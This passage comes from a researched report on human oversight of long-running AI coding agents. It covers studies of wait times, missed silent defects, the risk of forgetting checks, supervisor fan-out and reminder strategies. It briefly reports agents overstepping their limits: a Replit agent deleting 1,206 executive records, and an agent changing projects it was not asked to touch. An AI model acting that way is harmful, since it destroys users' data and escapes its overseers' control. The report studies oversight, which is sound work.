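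| Median length of a wait | 76 seconds | 72 seconds |
| Waits in which the person left the agent's tab | 26 (46%) | 7 (11%) |
| Share of waiting time on other browser tabs | 35% | 13% |
| Feeling that attention was fragmented (median, 1 to 7) | 6 | 3 |
| Feeling of making progress during the wait | 2 | 5 |
| Mental demand | 2.5 | 5 |

Without the panel, people texted a partner, shopped for a gift, answered a manager's questions and looked at lunch menus. They switched away much more when making videos than when coding, probably because the screen showed little except a spinner, whereas a coding agent showed the program as it grew.

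The 35% covers only other browser tabs. Pu and colleagues counted time in other applications separately, and their logs didn't capture phone use. One participant used a phone instead of switching tabs, to keep the agent in view. The log would show that person as present throughout.

Sidecar kept people on the page, but using it took more mental effort. They had to work out what each suggestion meant and how it related to the agent's work, and suggestions about work several steps ahead were especially tiring. While the agent was still working, six participants discovered a decision they didn't want. But many paid more attention to the panel than to the code, and five said the panel's novelty affected how much they used it. A single one-hour session can't show whether they would still be reading it a month later.

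Waits this long give people time to forget what they were doing. In Dodhia and Dismukes's experiment, students interrupted for less than two minutes failed to return to their original task about half the time. The people in the Sidecar study seem to have had the opposite problem. Six of them described breaking off a side task to see whether the agent had stalled or needed something, and one said "your vigilance is everywhere". However, the agent's task was the reason they were on a video call with a researcher, so the call itself reminded them to check, which a budget meeting wouldn't do for a developer.

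### What the companies' records show

Companies that make agents can observe far more runs than any laboratory can, but they see only what users do inside the product. In data that Anthropic published in February 2026, people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions used full auto-approve in about 20% of them. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. The longest 0.1% of uninterrupted stretches of work grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January, then shortened somewhat while the number of users doubled.

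These figures predate August 2026, when Anthropic made a form of auto-approve the default for many users, so people probably approve less of the work themselves now. Newer figures show heavy use but not how long agents work alone. In a later report on how people use Claude Code, Anthropic said users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*, more than 70% of Codex users in May 2026 gave it a task that would take a person over an hour.

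Interruptions are the clearest sign that somebody was watching. Anthropic used Claude to classify the reasons for 500,000 interruptions and found that 32% were to correct the agent or supply missing technical information, while 17% were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users interrupt about 9% of turns, where a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. If their reasons are typical, they step in to correct or inform the agent in about 3% of turns. The share of turns that needed correcting could be close to that or much higher.

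Agents also stop by themselves. On complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and 11% of stops were to get approval before acting. These stops protect an absent user, but companies are removing many of them. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) reported that Codex pauses for human approval about 200 times less often when a separate agent reviews its actions.

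OpenAI's records of its own researchers show that people do come back to larger jobs. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. But we can learn little from this about how often people failed to come back, because the figure leaves out runs that failed when nobody returned to them. Some of the successful tasks may also have needed more interventions than they got, or earlier ones.

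The researchers could not have watched everything their agents did anyway. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 working days of agent time for every working day of human labour, so a researcher who spent the whole day watching one agent at a time would see less than a third of her share of the agents' work.

### What developers say they do

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 about how they supervise agents. Twelve of them worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. They put their effort into setting limits and agreeing on a plan before a run, and into reviewing the result afterward.

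Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this was because the developers gave agents small tasks. Small tasks finish quickly, and mistakes in them usually affect only a few files. When developers did notice trouble during a run, it was often from a rough sign, such as the agent taking unusually long. One developer found that an agent that had gone off course did not recover when redirected, and had to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again. For this developer, the main benefit of checking halfway through would be to end a failing run sooner, which could save hours on a four-hour run but very little time on a five-minute task.

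A year later, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 more. The 107 who answered the questions on supervision could choose several answers:

| How they supervise agents | Share |
|---|---|
| Interrupt, redirect or stop the agent while it works | 69% |
| Check the result at the end | 52% |
| Set limits before it starts | 51% |
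| Let it run with little active monitoring | 40% |
| Review changes step by step | 31% |
| Watch which files it reads | 26% |

The percentages for the first answer and "little active monitoring" add up to more than 100%, so at least ten people must have chosen both. The same person may therefore follow one run closely and ignore another. The 69% is also consistent with Anthropic's figure of 9%, because someone who interrupts one turn in eleven would still say she steps in.

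The respondents gave some good reasons for varying their attention. About 70% said they look more closely when the work is important or risky, and 32% said they relax once an agent has proved reliable. Other reasons were less reassuring. A deadline, for example, leaves less time to check an agent's work but doesn't make the agent any less likely to be wrong. One interviewee with three hours to deliver something described reading none of the agent's work, testing the result and shipping it. In the survey, 42% said they sometimes skip the agent's reasoning because they are short of time or tired, or because there is too much to read.

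Even with limits in place, some interviewees found unexpected results when they returned. One had asked an agent to change a single project but had given it access to the whole workspace, and it changed other projects too. Someone who checked only the intended project would have missed those changes.

Salerno and colleagues recruited through professional contacts and online communities, so people with strong opinions about agents may be overrepresented in their sample. People may also overstate how carefully they work. Nearly all the evidence comes from software, where tests and saved earlier versions make many mistakes easy to catch and undo. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), by Passi and Singh, draws instead on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. It describes a "goal-plan-execution gap" between what a user asks for and what the agent does, and warns that a small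 mistake can spread quickly because agents work fast and across several systems. A biologist who checks only at the end might find that an agent altered a dataset hours earlier and that later analyses depend on it.

### Coming back and missing the fault

When developers return to an agent's work, they seldom read all of it. One person Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed approved every line of code for serious projects, but another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Many took shortcuts by checking the agent's plan and assuming the agent had followed it, treating passing tests as proof that the code was correct, or skimming a summary of the changes. Some trusted the agent when the work was unfamiliar to them. Developers may also have to review everything again after the agent fixes a problem, because it may have changed something else.

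In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) measured how well people find faults in an agent's finished work. They gave 36 people six short Python programming tasks and an agent to write the code. In two of the tasks the code was correct. In two it had an obvious fault that made the automatic checks fail, and in the other two it had a *silent defect*, a fault that the checks did not catch. The participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions.

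One of the silent defects was in a program that was supposed to add up a member's charges and subtract any refunds, but ignored the refunds. Anyone who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen a nonzero balance, but rerunning the example supplied with the task might not have revealed the problem.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed (79%), they rated their confidence in the finished program at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was nearly the same whether they had fixed the defect or not. Halfway through the session, they saw how their first three programs had performed, but this did not significantly lower their confidence in the later ones.

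Most of them had made some effort to check. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far they got:

| Stage reached | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Received code with a silent defect | 71 |
| Did something beyond the compulsory automatic check | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed another two defects in other ways. The biggest drop was between the number of tasks in which they did something extra and the number in which they examined a specific risk. In 23 tasks, they made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its code without saying what to look for. In five others, they had the evidence in front of them but did not recognize what it meant.

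Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they found the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks in which they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone on repairs. They also spent a larger share of their time not typing when they found the defect, perhaps because they were reading and thinking. Judging checks by clicks and keystrokes could therefore make careful reviewers look idle. Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were a better guide than their confidence to whether they had found the defect. Sixteen people caught one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they said they had been more thorough on the one they caught.

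Programming skill seemed to help. The seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of their silent defects, while the six beginners fixed 17%. Experience with agents made no detectable difference, so using agents every day may not teach people to find the agents' mistakes.

Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that an obvious failure briefly makes people more attentive, and that a single success may be enough to undo this. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after an obvious one, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between.

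The two groups in this comparison were very small, with 12 people in one and six in the other. The published figures also differ by one fix. Dissanayake and colleagues say that participants fixed 40% of the 35 silent defects that followed an obvious failure, which would be 14, but the counts for the two groups, 12 and 1, add up to 13. If the missing fix belongs to the group with 11 tasks, that group's rate doubles from 9% to 18%.

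Participants who had not yet met an obvious failure in that round fixed 39% of their silent defects. If the extra alertness after an obvious failure had simply worn off, the people who had a correct task in between should have fallen back to about 39%, not to 9%. A success straight after a failure might make people less careful than they were at the start, but with six people, chance could easily explain part of the drop.

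The 39% isn't a general rate either, because the figure ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, and some participants saw little reason to try hard. Everyone was also sitting in front of the work, so the experiment didn't test whether people would remember to come back to it.

But a fault goes uncaught whether the developer misses it or forgets to look. Suppose she makes 80% of her planned checks on time and finds 39% of silent defects when she does. She would catch about 31% of them overall. A reminder that brought her back every time would raise that to 39%. If she instead found twice as many defects per check but still forgot a fifth of her checks, she would catch about 62%.

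### Neglect or good judgement?

Much of this behavior is sensible, even if it can look like neglect. A 76-second run is rarely worth checking before it ends. Developers say they check more carefully when more is at stake, and they limit possible damage by giving agents small tasks. Less supervision can also go with better results. Between August and December 2025, Anthropic's staff went from intervening an average of 5.4 times per session to 3.3, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

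The case for good judgement is weaker when people can't see their mistakes. To decide how often to check, the developer has to estimate how often the agent fails, and she bases that estimate on the failures she notices. Suppose the agent leaves a silent defect in 10 runs out of 100 and she finds 39% of them. She will think it fails in about four. The best interval between checks grows with the square root of the time between faults, so she would wait about 1.6 times as long between checks as she should. Her reasoning would be sound, but she wouldn't discover that her estimate was wrong until a defect caused visible trouble.

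Some usage data also suggest that people don't always watch agents most closely where it matters. Anthropic studied agents that other companies had built on its models and found some human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, where mistakes are presumably harder to spot. However, complex tasks are not always riskier, and approving every step becomes impractical when there are hundreds.

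Users say they skip checks both deliberately and through inattention. Before their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI about times when they had accepted its work without evaluating it properly. One said they knew what they were doing and that it was a matter of discipline. Another said that when they were very busy, they might not even realise they were doing it. Several noticed only when something went visibly wrong, such as when an AI system cited an article that did not exist. People may also later describe a lapse as a decision, because trusting the agent sounds better than forgetting about it.

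On balance, people seem fairly good at judging which runs need attention, but bad at judging whether they gave those runs enough. The second finding is better supported because it comes from an experiment, while the first relies mostly on what people say about themselves.

### Nobody has measured the forgetting

No published study appears to have measured how often people intend to go back to an agent and forget. *PM-Bench* (2026) tests prospective memory, which is remembering to do something later, in AI systems that use tools. It adapts Virtual Week, a laboratory game in which people move through imaginary days and have to remember errands.

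Reports of damage by agents help show whether people check on them only if the reports also establish where the user was and what she had planned. Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, retells a case from Fortune in which an entrepreneur spent days building a prototype with a coding agent from the company Replit. On the ninth day, the agent deleted 1,206 records of executives. The case is poor evidence of a user forgetting a running agent. The entrepreneur had written important constraints in capital letters and was already losing trust in the agent, which suggests that he was paying attention to it.

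A better study would be easy to design. When someone starts a run, the software could ask when she plans to check it, and then record when she does. If she is late, it could ask whether she forgot, was unable to come or decided to leave it, much as Kvavilashvili and Fisher questioned people who telephoned late. Having to choose and state a time would probably help people remember, so even this study would probably understate how often they forget.

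## How does the risk grow with longer runs and more agents?

Since nobody has measured how often people forget a running agent, we have to estimate the risk from assumptions. Suppose a developer misses 5% of her planned checks. That number is only an illustration. Failure rates in the memory experiments ran from 12% to 47%, while parents forget a child in the car far less often than that. If she misses each check with probability p, and missing one does not affect the others, the chance that she misses at least one of n checks is

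1 − (1 − p)^n

With a check every half hour, this gives:

| What she is running | Checks | p = 1% | p = 5% | p = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent for 2.5 hours | 4 | 4% | 19% | 59% |
| One agent for 4 hours | 7 | 7% | 30% | 79% |
| Six agents for 2.5 hours each | 24 | 21% | 71% | Over 99% |

A single agent working for twelve and a half hours would also need 24 checks, so the formula gives it the same 71% as the six agents.

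The 71% figure applies if she remembers or forgets each agent separately. If she checks all six at the same times, remembering one probably means remembering them all. She then has four occasions to remember and a 19% chance of missing at least one, but each miss leaves all six agents unchecked. On average she misses 1.2 checks either way.

### Why one missed check may cost little

A missed check does harm only if something has gone wrong, and then only by delaying the discovery. Suppose a fault arises at a random moment and she finds it at the next check she makes. If she checks every T minutes and never forgets, the fault waits T/2 minutes on average. Each missed check adds another T minutes, and on average she misses p/(1 − p) checks before she makes one. So

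average delay = T/2 + Tp/(1 − p)

For half-hour checks and p = 5%, the average delay is 15 minutes plus 1.6, or about 17 minutes. Forgetting therefore adds very little to the delay she accepted by choosing to check only every half hour. Even if she missed a fifth of her checks, the average would be 22.5 minutes, which is shorter than the 30 minutes she would get by checking hourly and never missing.

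Overlooking faults would add much more delay than forgetting checks. If she had only a 39% chance of finding a fault at each check, as Dissanayake and colleagues' participants did with silent defects, the average delay would be 62 minutes if she remembered every check and 66 minutes if she missed 5% of them.

### When one missed check leads to another

Missed checks probably aren't independent, though. If she misses the 11:00 check, she also misses the moment when she would have planned the 11:30 one, and she may wrongly believe she has already looked.

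Suppose she checks at 10:30, finds nothing wrong, and doesn't think of the agent again until 14:30. She has missed seven checks in a row. To keep the comparison fair, assume she still misses 5% of her checks overall, which means one lapse like this in every 140 planned checks, or 70 hours of running.

| | Independent misses | Seven misses in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Share of checks missed | 5% | 5% |
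| Average delay in finding a fault | 17 minutes | 21 minutes |
| Faults that wait over an hour | 1 in 400 | 1 in 23 |
| Faults that wait over two hours | 1 in 160,000 | 1 in 35 |

The average wait rises by only four minutes because most faults still arise in an ordinary half hour. But waits of more than two hours, which were almost impossible before, now follow about 3% of faults. A developer who judged her reliability by the average wait, or by the share of checks she made, would not notice the difference.

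Long waits matter more if damage builds up. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) lists several ways it can: a longer run gives an agent more opportunities to go wrong, the agent may keep and reuse a faulty result, and one error can cause several later ones. If damage grew with the square of the delay, the average fault would do about 3.5 times as much damage with the four-hour lapses as with independent misses. About 80% of the damage would come from faults that arose during those lapses, which take up less than 6% of the time. A limit on how long an agent may run unattended would prevent the worst of this damage.

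In records of real use, too, averages can hide a few very long gaps. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used Claude Code or Codex. The median wait for the developer's next message was 1.4 minutes, and 90% of waits were under 21 minutes. The mean was 47 minutes, because 1% of waits lasted nearly 14 hours or more. These waits are not lapses, since many must include nights and weekends, and the agent had usually finished its turn and was doing nothing.

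### How many machines can one person look after?

Robotics researchers have studied a related question, which is how many robots one person can supervise. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, start from a robot's *neglect time*, the time it can go without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Their simplest example is a robot that travels in whatever direction the user sets until it meets a tree or a rock, then stops and waits. *Interaction time* is how long the user needs to get it working well again. (Olsen and Goodrich prefer "interaction effort", since much of the work is thinking and is hard to time.) The number of robots that one person can keep working is the *fan-out*:

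fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

A robot that needs 5 minutes of attention after every 30 minutes of work takes up a seventh of its user's time, so she can run seven of them.

One study gives a rough idea of interaction time for agents. In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) timed eight people answering questions about what an agent had done. The participants took 145 seconds per question with a standard dashboard and 90 seconds with the researchers' own interface. If a check means answering two such questions, it takes about 5 minutes with the dashboard and 3 with the researchers' interface. For an agent that works well for 30 minutes at a time, the fan-out would be 7 with the dashboard and 11 with the researchers' interface.

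Olsen and Goodrich expected people to fall short of such numbers. The user has to remember the state of every robot, so each interaction takes more effort as the number of robots grows. A longer neglect time may not help either, if the user has to write much more elaborate instructions to get it. The user also can't easily tell when a robot's neglect time is over, because a robot closing in quickly on its target may be heading into a dead end.

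Agents with nearly the same accuracy can also need different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%.

### The time before anyone notices

The fan-out formula assumes that the user responds the moment a robot needs her. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, dropped this assumption. They added the time a machine spends waiting, either in a queue while the operator deals with another machine or because she hasn't noticed that it needs her:

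fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

With no waiting, this gives the same answer as Olsen and Goodrich's formula. It is more a cautious limit than an exact account of the operator's time, because while one machine waits for her, she is doing useful work on another.

Cummings and Mitchell tested the idea with 12 people, nine of whom had flown aircraft. Each supervised four simulated drones on a bombing mission in two half-hour sessions, one of them busier than the other. The drones flew themselves, but the operator had to change their plans when something unexpected happened. The average times were:

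| What the drone was waiting for | Average time |
|---|---|
| The operator to notice that it needed attention | 264 seconds |
| The operator to finish with another drone | 35 seconds |
| The operator to solve the problem | 82 seconds |

Adding the waiting times lowered the predicted fan-out in the busier session by 36% to 67%, depending on how much the software helped. The drop was still 36% when the software armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. One version of the software warned of busy periods ahead and suggested how to avoid them, but people became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they lost track of what the drones were doing.

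Only three people used each version, and the time they took to notice a problem varied widely, so the exact percentages mean little. But failing to notice problems caused most of the waiting even though the operators were at their screens with little else to do, and a developer in a meeting would presumably take longer to notice.

Her missed checks can be put into the same formula. Suppose again that an agent works well for 30 minutes and then needs her. If she relies on half-hourly checks and misses 5% of them independently, she takes about 17 minutes to notice. An alert might cut that to 5. Ignoring queues, the fan-out is:

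| Time to notice | 5-minute checks | 3-minute checks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 11 |
| 5 minutes | 4 | 4.8 |
| 17 minutes | 2.4 | 2.5 |

The faster interface would let her run four more agents if she noticed at once that an agent needed her, but it makes almost no difference if she takes 17 minutes to notice. She would gain more from noticing sooner than from the faster interface. However, the table is based on her being alerted whenever an agent needs her, and an agent that has gone wrong may not alert her.

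Queues would lower these numbers further. Jin, Fu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Calm Agent* that requests from several agents can each be reasonable but arrive at the same time. Software can group them, which may delay an urgent one, or put one first, which makes the others easier to overlook.

### What people do with several agents

Most people who use agents at work run one at a time. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) surveyed 1,100 developers and other professionals in late April. It found that 69% said they used a single agent, 17% several specialised agents and 16% several that overlapped or were coordinated. These must be shares of the people who use agents, since only 59% of the whole sample used them at work. Over three-quarters of those with several agents used them daily, compared with 54% of those with a single agent.

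Long, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ParallelPilot*, interviewed 14 experienced users about how they manage several coding agents. The participants were mostly researchers and research interns, and they did about 45% of their coding with agents in parallel. Eight said they usually ran three sessions at once. The most each person had run was generally between three and eight, though one described handing out small jobs to 20 sessions in the cloud. They typically started a second agent because they were waiting for the first.

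Ten of the 14 people arranged their screens so that they could see every session at a glance. But they often missed updates when they turned away, even briefly, and sometimes found that an agent had been waiting for an answer to a question nobody had seen. They most consistently missed questions and errors, which needed the quickest response. One person couldn't remember what they had told the first agent by the time they got back to it.

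Long and colleagues then built a tool that plans which jobs can run side by side, records each session and shows every agent's status on one screen. Sixteen developers, nearly all fairly new to running agents in parallel, worked on one set of six programming jobs with the tool and another set without it. They had 20 minutes for each set.

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Most agents running at once (average) | 2.31 | 3.25 |
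| People who finished all six jobs | 8 of 16 | 14 of 16 |
| Noticing when an agent finished or needed them (1 to 7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Feeling in control (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Success in redirecting agents (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |

People who noticed sooner ran more agents, as the fan-out formula predicts. The planning feature may be much of the reason, however, since the experiment didn't test the parts of the tool separately. The last two differences were small enough to be due to chance. Several participants said they thought less about the details when the tool kept track for them, and one was less inclined to inspect an agent's work closely. The experiment didn't require anyone to review code, so it can't show whether participants missed more faults.

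None of this evidence shows how well people supervise several agents over a whole day. Long and colleagues' participants sat in front of the agents for 20 minutes at a time, and Dhanorkar and colleagues say that oversight of longer and more complex tasks still needs study. Supervision of several agents is also difficult to measure. The evaluation group METR (2026) reported in February that its records of the time developers spent on each task were unreliable for those who ran several agents at once.

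### The most useful thing to measure

The best single addition to these estimates would be how long a lapse lasts. If the developer misses a share q of her checks, always m in a row, the average delay in finding a fault is

T/2 × (1 + q(m + 1))

Doubling q adds as much to the delay as doubling m + 1, but we know much less about m. The memory experiments suggest a range for q, with the top about four times the bottom. A lapse might end at the next check, leaving an hour between looks, or it might last from 4:30 p.m. until 8:30 the next morning, which is 16 times as long. If she misses 12% of her half-hourly checks, the average delay is 19 minutes in the first case and 73 minutes in the second.

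Activity logs like those Zhu and colleagues collected already record when people come back, so researchers could use them to estimate m if they also asked people what they had intended.

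## Which plans, reminders and alerts bring people back?

A lapse ends when something reminds the developer of her agent. She can leave that to chance or arrange it in advance, and the arrangements differ in how much they rely on her memory. With a plan, she has to recognise the right moment herself. With an alarm, she has to remember to set it and then act when it sounds. With an alert the software sends by default, she only has to act.

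### Plans that name the moment

An *implementation intention* is a plan that ties an action to a specific situation, in the form "when X happens, I will do Y". The idea comes from the psychologist Peter Gollwitzer. Gollwitzer and Oettingen contrast it with an ordinary goal, such as "I want to keep an eye on the agent", which leaves open when, where and how to act. The plan specifies all three and links the situation to the action in memory, so that the situation can prompt the action.

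Gollwitzer and Sheeran pooled 94 studies with over 8,000 participants in 2006 and found that if-then plans helped people reach their goals, with an effect of 0.65 standard deviations. The effect on prospective memory alone (remembering to do something later) seems to be smaller for young adults. *The effect of implementation intention on prospective memory* (2015), a meta-analysis of 36 comparisons, reports an effect of 0.445 for them, or 0.590 when they also pictured themselves carrying out the plan. For older adults, the effect was 0.680.

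If the developer now makes 80% of her planned checks, a standard conversion from effect sizes to odds implies that an improvement of 0.445 would bring her to about 90%, so she would miss half as many. Picturing the plan might bring her to 92%.

Some studies outside the laboratory found much larger gains. Dismukes reports that implementation intentions helped people to exercise, examine their breasts for lumps, take medication and finish homework, and that in some studies they improved performance two- to fourfold. A success rate can quadruple only if it starts at 25% or less, so someone who already makes most of her checks has less to gain from a plan.

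Psychologists are unsure how these plans work. In the 2015 meta-analysis, young adults with a plan were slightly slower at their ongoing task (0.224 standard deviations), which suggests that they were monitoring for the cue. They should not need to do that if a plan only strengthens the link between a cue and an action. Meeks and Marsh also found that plans helped people respond to any animal name, although nobody could have linked a plan to every animal in advance. They suggested that forming the plan makes the task seem more important. If that is the main reason plans work, the benefit might fade during a long, absorbing meeting.

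Dismukes advises people to think about what they will be doing when the moment comes, choose something they are bound to notice, and imagine acting on it. The developer knows she will be in a budget meeting at half past ten, and that the finance director will be showing slides. So she could write:

> When the finance slides end, I will go to my desk and read the list of tests the agent has deleted. When I have read it, I will choose the time of my next check before I close the window.

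This turns a time-based intention into an event-based one. The second sentence covers the next check, which she might otherwise forget to plan. "When the meeting winds down" would be a worse cue, because a meeting winds down over several minutes and nobody announces it. Dismukes gives the similar example of "arriving at the office", which involves unlocking a door, putting down a bag and sitting down, and suggests that a single, simple cue would probably work better.

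The plan fails if the meeting skips the slides or never finishes them. A friend of Dismukes left a book bag against the door she normally used to reach her car, but she happened to leave by another door and forgot it. The developer could add a second plan for the most likely disruption, such as "If someone stops me on the way out, I will tell them I have to look at something first."

### Checklists and obstacles

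The developer could leave herself a cue instead of relying on an event in the meeting. Dismukes thinks the best cues physically prevent a person from carrying on. Pilots who have to break off a checklist sometimes put it between the throttle levers, so they can't push the levers forward for take-off without seeing it. The developer could similarly leave the agent's window open over her email, so she has to move it before answering messages.

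People can stop noticing a reminder that doesn't get in their way. Dismukes once stuck a note to the edge of his screen to remind himself to leave the computer on for a Tuesday backup. By Tuesday he was so used to the note that he switched the computer off as usual.

Checklists have better evidence behind them than most memory aids. Dismukes cites a 2009 study by Haynes and colleagues in which complications after surgery fell from 11% to 7%, and deaths from 1.5% to 0.8%, when hospitals introduced a checklist. Haynes and colleagues did not report which errors the checklist prevented. Dismukes thinks forgotten steps were very probably among them, but better communication in the operating theatre could have helped too.

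Someone still has to start a checklist and return to it after an interruption, which pilots sometimes fail to do. Dismukes recommends starting checklists when there is little else to do and tying critical steps to events that stand out. For example, pilots are safer setting the flaps right after starting the engines than while taxiing. By the same reasoning, the developer should arrange her first check as soon as she starts the agent, before she looks for her meeting papers.

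A checklist can also improve the check itself. If a developer's checklist begins "compare the number of tests with the number at the start", she will look for deleted tests even if all the tests shown have passed.

### Setting a reminder

An alarm removes the need to notice the right moment. In *Between Alarms and Scheduling*, Silva, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) tested how much this helps. They asked 152 students to send an email at 7 p.m. two days later, and counted it as on time if it arrived within 15 minutes of then. One group had to rely on memory. Before leaving the laboratory, the second group set a reminder of their own, such as a phone alarm, and the third wrote the email and scheduled it to go out automatically.

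| | Memory only | Own reminder | Scheduled email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email sent on time | 37% | 84% | 92% |
| Average confidence beforehand (0 to 100) | 65 | 89 | 93 |
| Times they thought of it over the two days | 5.8 | 3.5 | 2.6 |

The reminder's effect is about 1.2 standard deviations, more than twice the 0.445 standard deviations for implementation intentions. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed, but the gap is wide. The difference between 84% and 92% could easily be due to chance.

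Even with a reminder, about one student in six failed to send the email on time. People who hear an alarm still have to stop what they are doing and act. Four of the scheduled emails also failed to go out on time, possibly because of mistakes in setting them up. A developer can't schedule a check the way a student can schedule an email, because a check requires her judgement.

Reminders can help even more in the laboratory. *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading* cites experiments by Gilbert and colleagues in which reminders cut memory errors to a tenth or less. In Gilbert's basic task, people drag numbered circles in sequence to the bottom of a box, but must remember to drag certain circles to another side. They can remind themselves by moving those circles next to the correct side at the start. People did this more often when they had three circles to remember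 than when they had one, and when the experimenter interrupted them.

People sensibly set more reminders when they are more likely to forget. But Gilbert also found that they set fewer when they felt confident, regardless of how good their memory was. This could leave confident people without reminders they need. The students in Silva's study who relied on memory were 65% confident on average, but only 37% sent the email on time.

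People aren't always overconfident about their memory, however. When Gilbert and colleagues offered participants fewer points for using reminders, the participants still used them more often than was worthwhile. The task was hard enough that they made many mistakes in quick succession, so they could hardly overlook how often they forgot. But a developer who misses a check may never find out, particularly if the agent was doing well.

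Setting an alarm usually takes so little effort that people hardly need to judge whether they would remember without it. If it takes ten seconds and prevents a missed check one time in ten, it is worth setting when a missed check wastes more than 100 seconds on average. Suppose an agent goes wrong once in ten hours, and each minute's delay in noticing adds three minutes of repair. The chance of a fault in any half hour is about 5%, and missing a half-hourly check leaves a fault unnoticed for another 30 minutes, which adds 90 minutes of repair. A missed check therefore adds about 4.5 minutes of repair on average, so the alarm saves more than twice the time it takes to set.

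### When the reminder fails

People who trust a reminder think less about the task, as Silva's table shows. In *Let it go*, Dupre and Ball (2026) tested what happens when a trusted reminder fails to appear. Their 320 students decided whether strings of letters were words. They also had to press the space bar whenever they saw certain words, such as "dune", and type a partner word, such as "manor". Two of the three groups first did a session in which the word pairs stayed at the top of the screen as a reminder. Before the second session, the experimenters told one of these groups that the reminders would definitely appear again and told the other that there was a 50% chance. Half of each group then saw reminders and half did not.

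| What students expected | Correct when reminders appeared | Correct when none appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders for certain | 76% | 15% |
| A 50% chance of reminders | 75% | 21% |
| No reminders | – | 24% and 29% (two samples) |

Students who were certain they would get reminders reported thinking about the special words about 15% of the time while waiting, compared with about 40% for those who expected none. The groups had not differed in the first session, so people seem to have started rehearsing less only after they saw the reminders work.

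Students who were promised reminders that never came did worse than students who expected none (15% against 29%). Dupre and Ball call this drop suggestive because the statistical evidence is modest. The students also waited only minutes, and the experimenters supplied the reminders.

Even if the drop is real, it is a weak argument against reminders. Suppose the developer trusts an alarm completely but it works only a quarter of the time. On these figures she would succeed 30% of the time (a quarter of 76% plus three-quarters of 15%), still slightly better than relying on memory. The drop is a better reason to make sure the alarm works, for instance by checking before the meeting that her phone isn't on silent.

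*Effects of Offloading on Concurrent Prospective Memory Tasks* concludes that reminders help people complete the task at hand but may make them worse at carrying out other intentions they hold at the same time. If so, a developer who sets an alarm for one run could be more likely to forget a second run that has none. She can avoid this by setting an alarm for each run, or one alarm that names them all.

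Alarms also do little for someone who can't remember whether she has already checked. Vedhara and colleagues gave older patients a task to perform once in each of 20 blocks. Dismukes reports that a sound, alone or with a visual cue, substantially reduced how often they forgot the task, but not how often they did it twice. A pill organiser deals with both errors, because an empty compartment shows that the person has taken the pill. Park and colleagues found, though, that only one in three organisers sold over the counter seemed to help arthritis patients. The equivalent for an agent would be a line in its window showing when the developer last opened the log and how much the agent has done since.

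### Alerts in cars

Alarms and plans help only people who expect to forget. Many parents don't think they could forget a child in a car, so carmakers have built alerts that nobody has to set. For the same reason, Consumer Reports' *Guide to Rear Seat Reminder Systems* recommends that cars come with these alerts switched on.

Most rear-seat reminder systems in cars detect only that someone opened and closed a rear door shortly before or during the drive, not whether a child is inside. They show a message such as "Look in rear seat" when the driver switches off the engine. Consumer Reports (2023) counted end-of-trip reminders in 82 models, 77% of those it considered, and sensors that detect an occupant in 11 models, or 10%.

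Prasad and Snyder (2024), in *Testing Rear-Door-Logic Based Unattended Child Reminder Systems*, tried out 12 cars of the first kind for the US road safety agency, NHTSA. One car had two modes, which made 13 systems. On simple trips, in which a driver put a child-sized dummy in the back, drove off and left it there, every system gave some alert at the end. But in 24 of 74 tests, the car gave no alert although there was a "child" in it:

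| Situation | Systems that gave no alert |
|---|---|
| A child climbs into a parked car alone | 13 of 13 |
| The driver stops for fuel, then drives on | 9 of 13 |
| One of two children gets out partway | 2 of 13 |

None of these was a malfunction, in that the owner's manuals had not promised an alert in those situations. Unlike the first situation, the fuel stop involves a driver's memory. Nine systems gave their one alert when the driver switched off the engine at the pump, then stayed silent unless someone opened a rear door again. The father in Hosking's inquest who drove home with his three-year-old son in the car had stopped for petrol on the way, so an alert of this kind would have come at the petrol station and not at home.

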